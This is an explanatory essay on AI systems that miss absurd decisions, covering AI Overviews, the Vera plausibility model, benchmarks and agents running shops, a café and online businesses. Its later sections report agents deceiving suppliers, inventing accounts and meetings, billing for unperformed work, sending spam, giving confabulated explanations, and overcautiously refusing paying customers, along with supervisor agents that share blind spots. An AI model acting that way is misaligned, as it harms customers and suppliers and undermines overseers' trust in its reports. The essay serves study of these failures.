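Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 patient cases containing 91 medication errors and gave them to language models and six pharmacists. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm. Pharmacists working with the model caught 66% of them, about one and a half times as many as those working alone.

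These cases were much harder than the UCSF order. The typical patient took about a dozen drugs, and many of the errors were subtle interactions or doses that needed adjusting. The model is also from 2024, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Still, only about a third of the problems it reported were real, even though the test had more than two planted errors per patient. On an ordinary ward, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the same model's reports would be false alarms.

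The benefit of combining the model with a pharmacist is also less certain than later work suggests. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) cites the study as showing that the combination detected significantly more errors than either alone. Across all types of error, pharmacists found 61% with the model and 46% without it, but Ong and colleagues report that average accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the model, the pharmacists, and the two combined (p = 0.38). With only six pharmacists, the differences could be due to chance.

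Dosing errors, the kind that nearly killed the boy at UCSF, were the only category in which pharmacists did worse with the model's help. They caught 52% of these errors on their own and 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues note that the model had not been trained on a curated, up-to-date set of dosing guidelines, and they compare the result with a study in which an AI system's wrong predictions made radiologists less accurate.

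## A search engine that recommended glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are short answers, written by a language model, that appear above the ordinary search results with links to web pages. Users soon found strange ones. According to Fortune (2024), the advice in one for keeping cheese on a pizza was to mix "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Another, shown to a reporter, included the claim that eating the right rocks is healthy because they contain minerals.

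Both answers began as jokes. The rocks advice apparently came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, and MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* says some of the odd answers came from decade-old comments meant as spoofs.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, gave the company's explanation in Google's blog post *AI Overviews*. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so hardly any serious pages covered the subject, a situation she called a "data void". But a geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and the overview "faithfully linked" to it. Reid added that many other screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant.

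The data void explains the advice to eat rocks better than the advice to put glue on pizza. The question about rocks was itself nonsensical, so a good reply would have challenged it. In the pizza case, only the answer was absurd. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* points out that how to get cheese to stick to pizza is an ordinary question, which the older search engine had handled well.

### How an accurate summary became bad advice

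Google designed AI Overviews to show only information that top search results support. Its ranking system finds relevant pages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Google says that overviews therefore generally don't make things up the way other language-model products might.

This protects against invented facts, but an answer is still only as reliable as its source page. Comparing the glue answer with its source would have found nothing wrong, just as the barcode scan at UCSF found nothing wrong with 38½ tablets. The process Google describes doesn't test whether the advice makes sense. The language model's training data almost certainly contained enough about glue to show that it isn't food, so this was probably another case of a model failing to use what it had learned.

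Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire, and cut back on forum posts and other user-generated content that could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some types of queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened the rules for health questions.

The changes Google described control which questions get an overview and which pages feed it, but none of them checks the finished answer. Filtering sources can exclude useful pages, because forums often have first-hand advice that is hard to find elsewhere. It can also let bad pages through. A list of satirical websites would not have caught the rocks article, which was on a software company's site. Fortune reported in mid-June that the glue advice was still appearing.

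Google also said it had found content-policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it doesn't measure how often overviews were absurd.

### Training a model to judge plausibility

A research prototype for checking the answer itself already existed. In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model to score the plausibility of a single statement from 0 to 1, using only everyday knowledge and without looking anything up.

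Ordinary text isn't labelled as sensible or silly, so the researchers built about 7 million labelled statements from existing material. They took 19 collections of commonsense questions and joined each question to each of its possible answers. A typical multiple-choice question gave one true statement and several false ones. Most of the data came from two databases of everyday facts, where they made false statements by replacing the subject with a random one, so "dogs bark" might become "spoons bark". They also had a small language model generate 50 answers to a question, and turned three to which it assigned a very low probability into extra false statements.

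For each statement, Vera computes a raw number z and converts it to a score s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that a question about keeping cheese on pizza produces these three statements (the example and its numbers are invented):

| Cheese stays on better if you use... | True? | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| thicker sauce | yes | 2 | 0.88 |
| more sauce | no | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| glue in the sauce | no | −1 | 0.27 |

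Training reduces a weighted sum of three penalties. The first is calculated for each statement separately, and is −ln(s) for a true statement and −ln(1 − s) for a false one. In this example, most of it comes from "more sauce", which is false but scores above 0.5. The second compares statements from the same question, which trains the model to separate sentences that share most of their words. It divides e^z for the true statement by the total of e^z for all three, which gives 0.79, and takes the negative logarithm. The result is only 0.24 because the true statement is already well ahead. The third pulls the model's activations for true statements closer together and away from those for false ones. Removing this third penalty hurt Vera's performance mainly on kinds of question that were not in its training data.

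Early versions were overconfident. Liu and colleagues corrected this by dividing z by a constant, chosen so that the scores matched actual accuracy on separate data. After this correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the question benchmarks was at most 3 percentage points.

Vera has about 5 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023, but it did better than much larger models. On two groups of benchmarks it had not trained on, it averaged 82% and 83%, compared with 77% and 70% for GPT-4. The comparison may understate GPT-4's ability, because the researchers could not see the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

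Vera also worked as a filter on other models' text. In one experiment, GPT-3 wrote background facts to help a smaller model answer commonsense questions. The smaller model scored 60.5% alone, 67.4% with all of GPT-3's facts, and 70.7% when Vera first removed every fact it scored at 0.5 or below.

The test closest to the glue case used 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT that people had posted online, along with a corrected version of each. Vera flagged 20 of the 27 errors and wrongly flagged two of the corrected statements. Some of its scores were:

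| ChatGPT's error, and the correction | Score for the error | Score for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| A marble sinks in mercury / floats | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 70 is smaller than 58 / larger | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| A cube has eight faces / six | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| A triangle can have a diagonal / cannot | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| A lunar eclipse can come the day after a solar one / cannot | 0.86 | 0.48 |

Both false alarms are in the last two rows, and both corrected statements used the word "impossible". Liu and colleagues warn that negation and paraphrasing can cause Vera to make mistakes. Half of the statements in this test were errors, which also makes the filter look better than it would if errors were rarer. If only one statement in 100 were an error, the same rates would produce about ten false alarms for every error caught. This estimate is rough because it is based on just two false alarms.

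Vera's more serious limit for detecting absurdity in context is that it requires self-contained statements. An order for 120 eggs is plausible until one learns that the kitchen has no stove. Even the glue advice could be reasonable for someone preparing a pizza to be photographed rather than eaten. Liu and colleagues left context-dependent statements to future work.

General-purpose language models have since taken over much of this role, because a developer can use one to judge an answer without first collecting millions of labelled statements. But developers lose Vera's calibrated score, which let them choose a threshold and know roughly what it meant. General models also sometimes disagree. Arena, which ranks language models, uses three of them to judge replies to nonsensical questions, and they agree on the outcome about 80% of the time.

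### How reliable everyday judgement is now

The best models have about the same average accuracy as people on SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers used to claim on its website that people beat every model, but they have crossed that out.

An average score can hide individual failures that look ridiculous. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a test to expose such failures. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a photograph and asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The original prompt in each family had to be simple and relatable, and a leading model had to fail it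 in a way that appeared "logically absurd".

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, which requires a model to answer all four versions in a family correctly in repeated attempts. The same five models passed 86% of the families on average. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model in the main comparison passed 18.6%.

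These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary use. Each original prompt had to make at least one of five earlier models fail at least once in four attempts, so the test is harder than ordinary work. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because people usually decide whether to trust a model with a job by trying it a few times. For the best five models, about one family in seven contained a failure that such a trial could easily miss.

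A system that acts thousands of times a day will run into those failures. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day with 97% accuracy, it makes 300 mistakes. At 99.9%, it still makes ten. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors also accumulate within a single job. If each step has a 97% chance of being correct, a job that needs 23 correct steps in a row is more likely to fail than to succeed.

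The errors must cluster in particular families, though, because the five models did better than they would have if their errors were random. A model that is right 98% of the time and errs at random would succeed on both attempts at each of four versions only 85% of the time, and more attempts would lower that further. Yet all five could solve every family when allowed several tries, which suggests that sampling a model more than once would reveal some of these errors, because its answers would disagree.

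Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31%, and miscounting objects another 23%, according to Rojas. The exam has more image prompts than text prompts (316 against 228), but images still produced at least about twice as many errors per prompt. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. This makes sense, because a model that fails to see a mug in a photograph is unlikely to find it by reasoning for longer.

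*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. Like MYCIN, a plausibility check that relies on a camera can't use a fact that never reached it. The best models are now much more dependable in text, where the advice about glue and rocks appeared.

### How often AI search answers are still wrong

The largest recent measurement of AI Overviews tested factual accuracy. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google said the study had "serious holes".

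The New York Times, quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, calculated that this error rate means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, so the real number could be far lower.

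Wrong answers also aren't always absurd. Most errors on a factual test are probably plausible, like the composer's wrong birth year, so the study doesn't measure how often overviews still give advice like putting glue on pizza. Measuring that would require reading the answers to a large sample of ordinary searches and judging whether each makes sense.

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. As accuracy improved, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. The glue answer had the opposite fault, since it was wrong even though its source fully supported it. A search engine needs to check answers for both support and plausibility because the two checks catch different errors.

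### Whether models challenge a nonsensical question

The reply to the rocks query should have rejected the question. Arena uses BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, to measure whether models do this. Its second version has 100 questions that use real terms from fields such as medicine, law and finance but make no sense. A reply gets full marks only if it clearly identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage with it.

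Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the rate of clear pushback on this test ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while the best OpenAI and Google models in the results, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, each reached 48%. Claude models improved quickly, from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 79% for Sonnet 4.5, and Arena takes this as a sign that developers can train the ability. Newer models have come out since these results.

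More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests this is because reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use extra thinking to build an answer. This explanation fits the results, but Arena did not test it by training models in different ways.

The scores need careful interpretation. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* objects that the benchmark mixes detection with response style, because a model that spots the problem and then tries to be helpful loses marks. Gostev (2026) argues in *What Do Models Still Suck At?* that adding a disclaimer is not the same as rejecting an invalid premise, and that difference matters to someone about to act on the answer. The benchmark has no sensible questions, so, like the test by Wu and colleagues, it cannot measure false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also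 one of the three judges.

An engineering test avoids most of these problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and a single changed value or assumption made the other physically impossible. The prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed, but every reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A program graded the replies, so no judging model affected the scores.

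Three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Claude Haiku 4.5 only two. False alarms on the valid versions were rare except from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. On a test with only impossible problems, those ten rejections would have looked like good judgement.

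In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The loads must lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading showing the end 2.84 mm lower. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading contradicted the rest of the problem, set it aside, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved".

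Three recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those cases the reply, like Fable's, stated the flaw and answered a corrected version. An engineer reading the whole reply would learn of the flaw, but software that reads only the status would pass the result on as a normal solution.

Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider with "flawed" as the alternative to "solved", and asked the models to name and explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid problems.

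## Shops and a café run by language models

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Its partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents manage real businesses. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of more vending machines, a café in Stockholm and 15 online businesses. The agents set prices, placed orders and made promises to customers, so their absurd decisions could cost money. People could also tell the agents what was wrong, and Andon Labs and Anthropic recorded what happened next.

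### Metal cubes and a $3 Coke Zero

The first shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shopkeeper was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was also told that the shop could store about 30 of each product and that orders should not be much larger than that.

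An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and other people then ordered metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices without research, bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

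Staff pointed out some of these mistakes, with little effect. One customer told Claudius about the free Coke Zero, but it carried on as before. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The discount was effectively a price cut for nearly everyone, and it meant a loss on anything Claudius had marked up by less than a third. Claudius replied that the customer had made an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

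If noticing an absurdity means acting differently because of it, Claudius noticed the discount problem for only a few days and never noticed the Coke Zero problem. Limited memory is one likely reason. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the shop's full history was too long to fit, so Claudius relied on notes. It would have lost any decision that it didn't write down or look up again. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That could explain the discounts but not the Coke Zero price, since lowering it would also have pleased customers.

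When people pointed out an absurdity, the model could also respond with a new one. On April 1, 2025, Claudius said that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with the team that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, it stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

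### A Cybertruck for a dollar

By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven vending machines in the offices of several companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet sold every item for $1, including special orders. When a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, the agent said yes and added it to an order of cubes and snacks, for a total of $14.

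It also offered customers $50 of shop credit for $1. A customer called Ben in the report asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, and he told it to do the maths correctly. It then gave him $50,000 of credit and let him pay the $1,000 out of that, so the shop received no money. After his $13 of Happy Hour orders, Ben had $48,987 of credit left.

The agent's corrected arithmetic was right, as the pricing software's had been for the fly book, but unlike that software, the agent could also work out what the sale would cost. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, it estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It sent Andon Labs an urgent message asking whether to revise the orders, and eventually cancelled them. But it never got its accounts entirely right, and in the same message it described Ben's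 $1,000 as a major injection of cash.

Andon Labs says that reminding its agents of their profit goal, and telling them to consider whether a plan is feasible, can effectively counter customers' demands. The Happy Hour supports this, but the report gives no success rate, and the reminders came from employees or well-meaning customers who had already seen a problem. An automatic reminder would work without someone noticing a problem first. Andon Labs sends its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, but this may be too infrequent, since an agent can give away a lot in a day.

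Human approval is slower but more reliable, at least when the reviewer pays attention. A customer who pretended to have $1 million asked one agent for cutting-edge language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email to MIT about licensing some. A human reviewer stopped it from being sent.

A customer also distracted the Happy Hour agent by asking it to put a trust score and a business score in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent was trying harder to raise these scores than to make a profit. It gave Ben ten out of ten for both while he was taking the $50,000, so judging its decisions by these scores would not have shown it that anything was wrong.

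### Looking up the cost before quoting a price

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the changes Anthropic and Andon Labs made to the office shop for its second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Its stock list always showed what it had paid for each item, it could use a web browser to compare suppliers, and it could send customers a payment link before ordering anything for them. It still had to ask a human before making a purchase.

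Anthropic also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either to a customer who asked for a new product. The quoted prices tended to go up and the delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

Anthropic counts the procedure among the most effective changes, and there is good reason to expect it to work. Models that had failed to use a fact could usually state it when Wu and colleagues asked about it directly. With a checklist, the agent has to answer the relevant question before each decision, so nobody else needs to spot the problem, but somebody has to think of the question in advance. The table below shows how a strict rule against selling below cost would have affected the decisions described so far. The rule is hypothetical, since Anthropic showed Claudius the cost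 but didn't forbid it to sell for less.

| Decision | Would the rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Metal cubes for less than Claudius paid | yes |
| A Cybertruck for $1 | yes, if the agent looks up the cost |
| $50 of shop credit for $1 | only if the rule treats credit as a cost |
| Coke Zero for $3 beside a free fridge | no |
| Payments to an invented account | no |
| Ignoring $100 for a $15 pack of Irn-Bru | no |

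The rule would also have false alarms. A shop with 20 sandwiches that expire tonight should sell them for whatever it can get.

The model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same months, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the procedure and the displayed costs. Anthropic also notes that the customers, its own employees, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the losses even if Claudius's judgment had not improved. A fair test would keep the model and the customers the same and remove one check at a time.

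The second phase is evidence about better models and outside checks. Nobody trained a model to run the shop in either phase, so neither shows whether training could teach an agent to notice a bad deal by itself. After the first phase, Anthropic suggested that reinforcement learning could reward sound business decisions and discourage selling heavy metals at a loss.

Claudius continued to make absurd decisions in situations that no procedure covered. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum. During a vote on a name for a new supervising agent, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for the name a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that Mihir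 himself had been elected chief executive of the business.

Anthropic then let reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the setups from both phases. The reporters talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Few real shops have customers this determined, but anyone who can profit from an agent's mistakes has a reason to look for them.

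### A supervisor with the same blind spots

The new supervisor, an agent named Seymour Cash, acted as the shop's chief executive. It set targets for Claudius, such as making no sales at a loss, and told it that every financial decision needed approval. The two agents discussed the business in their own Slack channel.

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. These figures alone don't show that supervision worked, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and either can cost a shop more than a discount. Seymour also refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

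Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots. Shared blind spots make a supervisor less likely to catch a shopkeeper's mistakes. Suppose a shopkeeper fails to see the problem with 20 out of every 100 absurd requests and passes those 20 on for approval. An equally good supervisor whose mistakes are unrelated to the shopkeeper's would miss 20% of them, or 4, while one with exactly the same blind spots would miss all 20.

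If the shopkeeper misses a share m of absurd requests and the supervisor misses a share k of those, the share that gets through both is m × k. Testing the supervisor alone on ordinary absurd requests would give 20% in both cases above, so k has to be measured on the requests the shopkeeper missed. In practice, two copies of a model may not have identical blind spots, since they have different instructions and see different messages. But a copy may judge the shopkeeper too kindly, because models tend to prefer their own output.

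An employee wanted a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Then another employee explained that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Most bystanders wouldn't have known about the law, so the contract was a mistake rather than an absurdity. Still, a second opinion from the same model had made the plan more elaborate without raising any objection.

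The two agents could also lead each other astray. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had chatted all night and moved on from business to "eternal transcendence". Stricter instructions eventually ended these all-night chats. Andon Labs saw something similar in its other shops, where agents' language grew more extreme as they exchanged messages. In one case, when human staff were slow to deal with refunds, an agent acting as chief executive began to describe the delay as a nuclear apocalypse.

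Using a different model as supervisor would reduce the shared blind spots, but it wouldn't supply missing facts. Andon Labs runs separate oversight agents that look for obvious misbehaviour in real time. To save money, these agents read only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often can't check whether a shopkeeper's claims are true. An agent that reads "the cubes are $40 each" can't flag a bad price unless it also has the shop's cost. Andon Labs therefore has another model read the longer records, which can reveal a bad sale only after it has happened.

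Dividing the work helped more than adding a manager. Anthropic introduced a third agent, Clothius, to design and order custom products such as T-shirts and stress balls, and many of these made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

### 120 eggs and no stove

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, staffed by human baristas and managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona did much of its work competently. It arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Euronews (2026) reports that it also advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire.

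Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

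Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with only a handful of employees, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, suggested that the cause was Mona's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of the text that the model reads, the model can no longer take it into account.

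This could well explain the first-aid kits, if Mona bought them one at a time and had forgotten the earlier ones. It could also explain the 3,000 gloves and the napkins, but only if they came from several orders. The order history would show whether Mona bought each item over several orders. Including a list of current stock in every prompt would test the explanation directly, since an agent that can see four first-aid kits on the list shouldn't order a fifth.

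Forgotten orders don't explain the eggs or the canned tomatoes. Mona ordered the eggs in the first week, when there was little to forget, and the problem was that the café had no stove, not that it already had eggs. Perhaps nobody had told Mona about the stove, in which case it lacked the relevant fact, like MYCIN. But it had that fact when it next suggested using the oven, which was also a bad idea. Mona remembered that the fresh tomatoes were spoiling, and canned ones do keep longer, but it overlooked that they were for sandwiches.

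A better memory would therefore prevent only some of these orders. A procedure like Claudius's might catch more, for example by requiring Mona to name the menu item each ingredient is for and the equipment needed to prepare it. This test would probably catch the eggs but might miss the canned tomatoes, because Mona had a use in mind for them.

Andon Labs later switched Mona from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5, after which the agent sometimes stopped reordering supplies. Under Gemini, Mona had ordered too much bread on some days. On others it had ordered too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A missing order is harder to check than an excessive one because most plausibility checks examine an action before it takes effect, and here there is no action. Catching a missing order requires a scheduled check, such as asking every afternoon whether there is enough bread for the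 next day.

The café has lost money throughout, although its early costs included setting up the business. AP (2026) reported that it made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, which Landymore puts at $21,000. Andon Labs' own figures were about $15,000 in spending and $9,000 in sales.

According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days by November 2026, and the fees for running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. At $10 a purchase, ten purchases would bring in $100, which would hardly pay one barista for the day. Mona's absurd orders of eggs, napkins and canned tomatoes cost little by comparison, so the café would have lost nearly as much without them.

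### An order for 72 eggs that nobody wanted

Agents now also shop for private customers. In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange that followed. Smith's agent said it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in his online shopping cart and could find no note explaining why it chose four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent concluded that it had added the eggs for no reason.

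The agent's first explanation was wrong, which is not surprising. When someone asks an agent why it did something earlier, the model writes a new answer from whatever records it has, and these may not include the cause. The explanation can therefore be a guess, even if it sounds reasonable. An engineer who wants to prevent another such order will learn more from a log of what the agent read and did than from the agent's explanation.

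Simple software could have caught this mistake by comparing the cart with Smith's list. Eggs weren't on the list, so the software wouldn't have needed to judge whether 72 were too many. The comparison would have worked because the list was right, unlike the order behind the barcode scan at UCSF. Human approval might also have caught the eggs, but according to the agent, Smith checked out the cart himself. Someone who uses an agent to save time may not read a long cart carefully, just as a physician may not read the hundredth alert of the day.

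### Fifteen businesses that all lost money

On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs started a test called Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and 77 hours to make a profit. The rules, listed in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), required the agents to think of their own products, deliver them within 24 hours and give refunds easily. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, get help from people or sell anything that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

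Every business lost money. The ranges in the table come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the revenue figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

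Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. An agent that did nothing and left the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. Over a period as short as 77 hours, a ranking by profit alone doesn't reveal when a system is declining every case. That would take a measure like coverage, the share of cases a system acts on.

Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times although the rules didn't allow it. It also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly, including in one case where a Santa actor was available in time. These refusals are false alarms, but the ranking didn't penalise them because each lost sale left a business at zero revenue, where it already was.

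According to Andon Labs, Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese summary of the test, reports that Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. The spending figures support that criticism, even though the results seem to prove Astra right. Adding Fable's revenue to its losses gives total costs of about $1,711, or $156 per sale. At that rate, the $447 spent on Astra's five businesses would have paid for about three sales. With so little spending, and with some customers turned away, the lack of sales is weak evidence of whether the businesses could have worked.

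Fable's businesses were probably closer to profitability than you would guess from the ranking. It sold $316 worth of the energy reports that builders need for permits, and $338 worth of same-day funeral programmes. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, just short of Fable's costs, though filling the extra orders would have raised those costs. A human founder might think it reasonable to lose $203 in the first three days to find out what sells.

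That doesn't make Fable's judgement good either. Its funeral business lost $503 on two sales, the largest loss of the 15 businesses. Five businesses per model, over three days in the Christmas season, are too few to show which model manages better. All the losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

Few of the decisions in this test were absurd in the way that a $1 Cybertruck is. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, which was dishonest but would not seem senseless to a bystander. Astra's caution looks sensible in any single case, and only the overall result of no sales in five businesses looks odd. A plausibility check that examines one action at a time would miss this, just as a 30% limit on daily price changes would never have stopped the fly book's price rises.

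Astra's inactivity was not unusual. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours, and almost all chose to sleep for most of that time. Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The most active agents did harm. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Making these agents more willing to act without improving their judgement would have produced more false invoices.

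Newer models look far more capable in a simulated shop. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. Of the five models shown, GPT-6 Astra finished with the highest average, $15,515, and Claude Opus 5.5 with the lowest, $9,235. The simulation supplies the vending machine and the business idea, whereas the agents in MMM-Bench had to come up with a product and find people who wanted it. That may be why a model closely related to GPT-6 Astra sold nothing to real customers.

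The three models that were new to the simulation also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a matter of written policy. A plausibility check would probably not flag any of this, since an invented price history, for example, is useful only if the supplier finds it believable.

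## Agents that report totals from incomplete data

A language-model agent had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool that read the table returned only half the rows, without an error message, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750. The agent added correctly, and $32,000 is an ordinary revenue figure, so the total looks absurd only to someone who knows that half the rows are missing.

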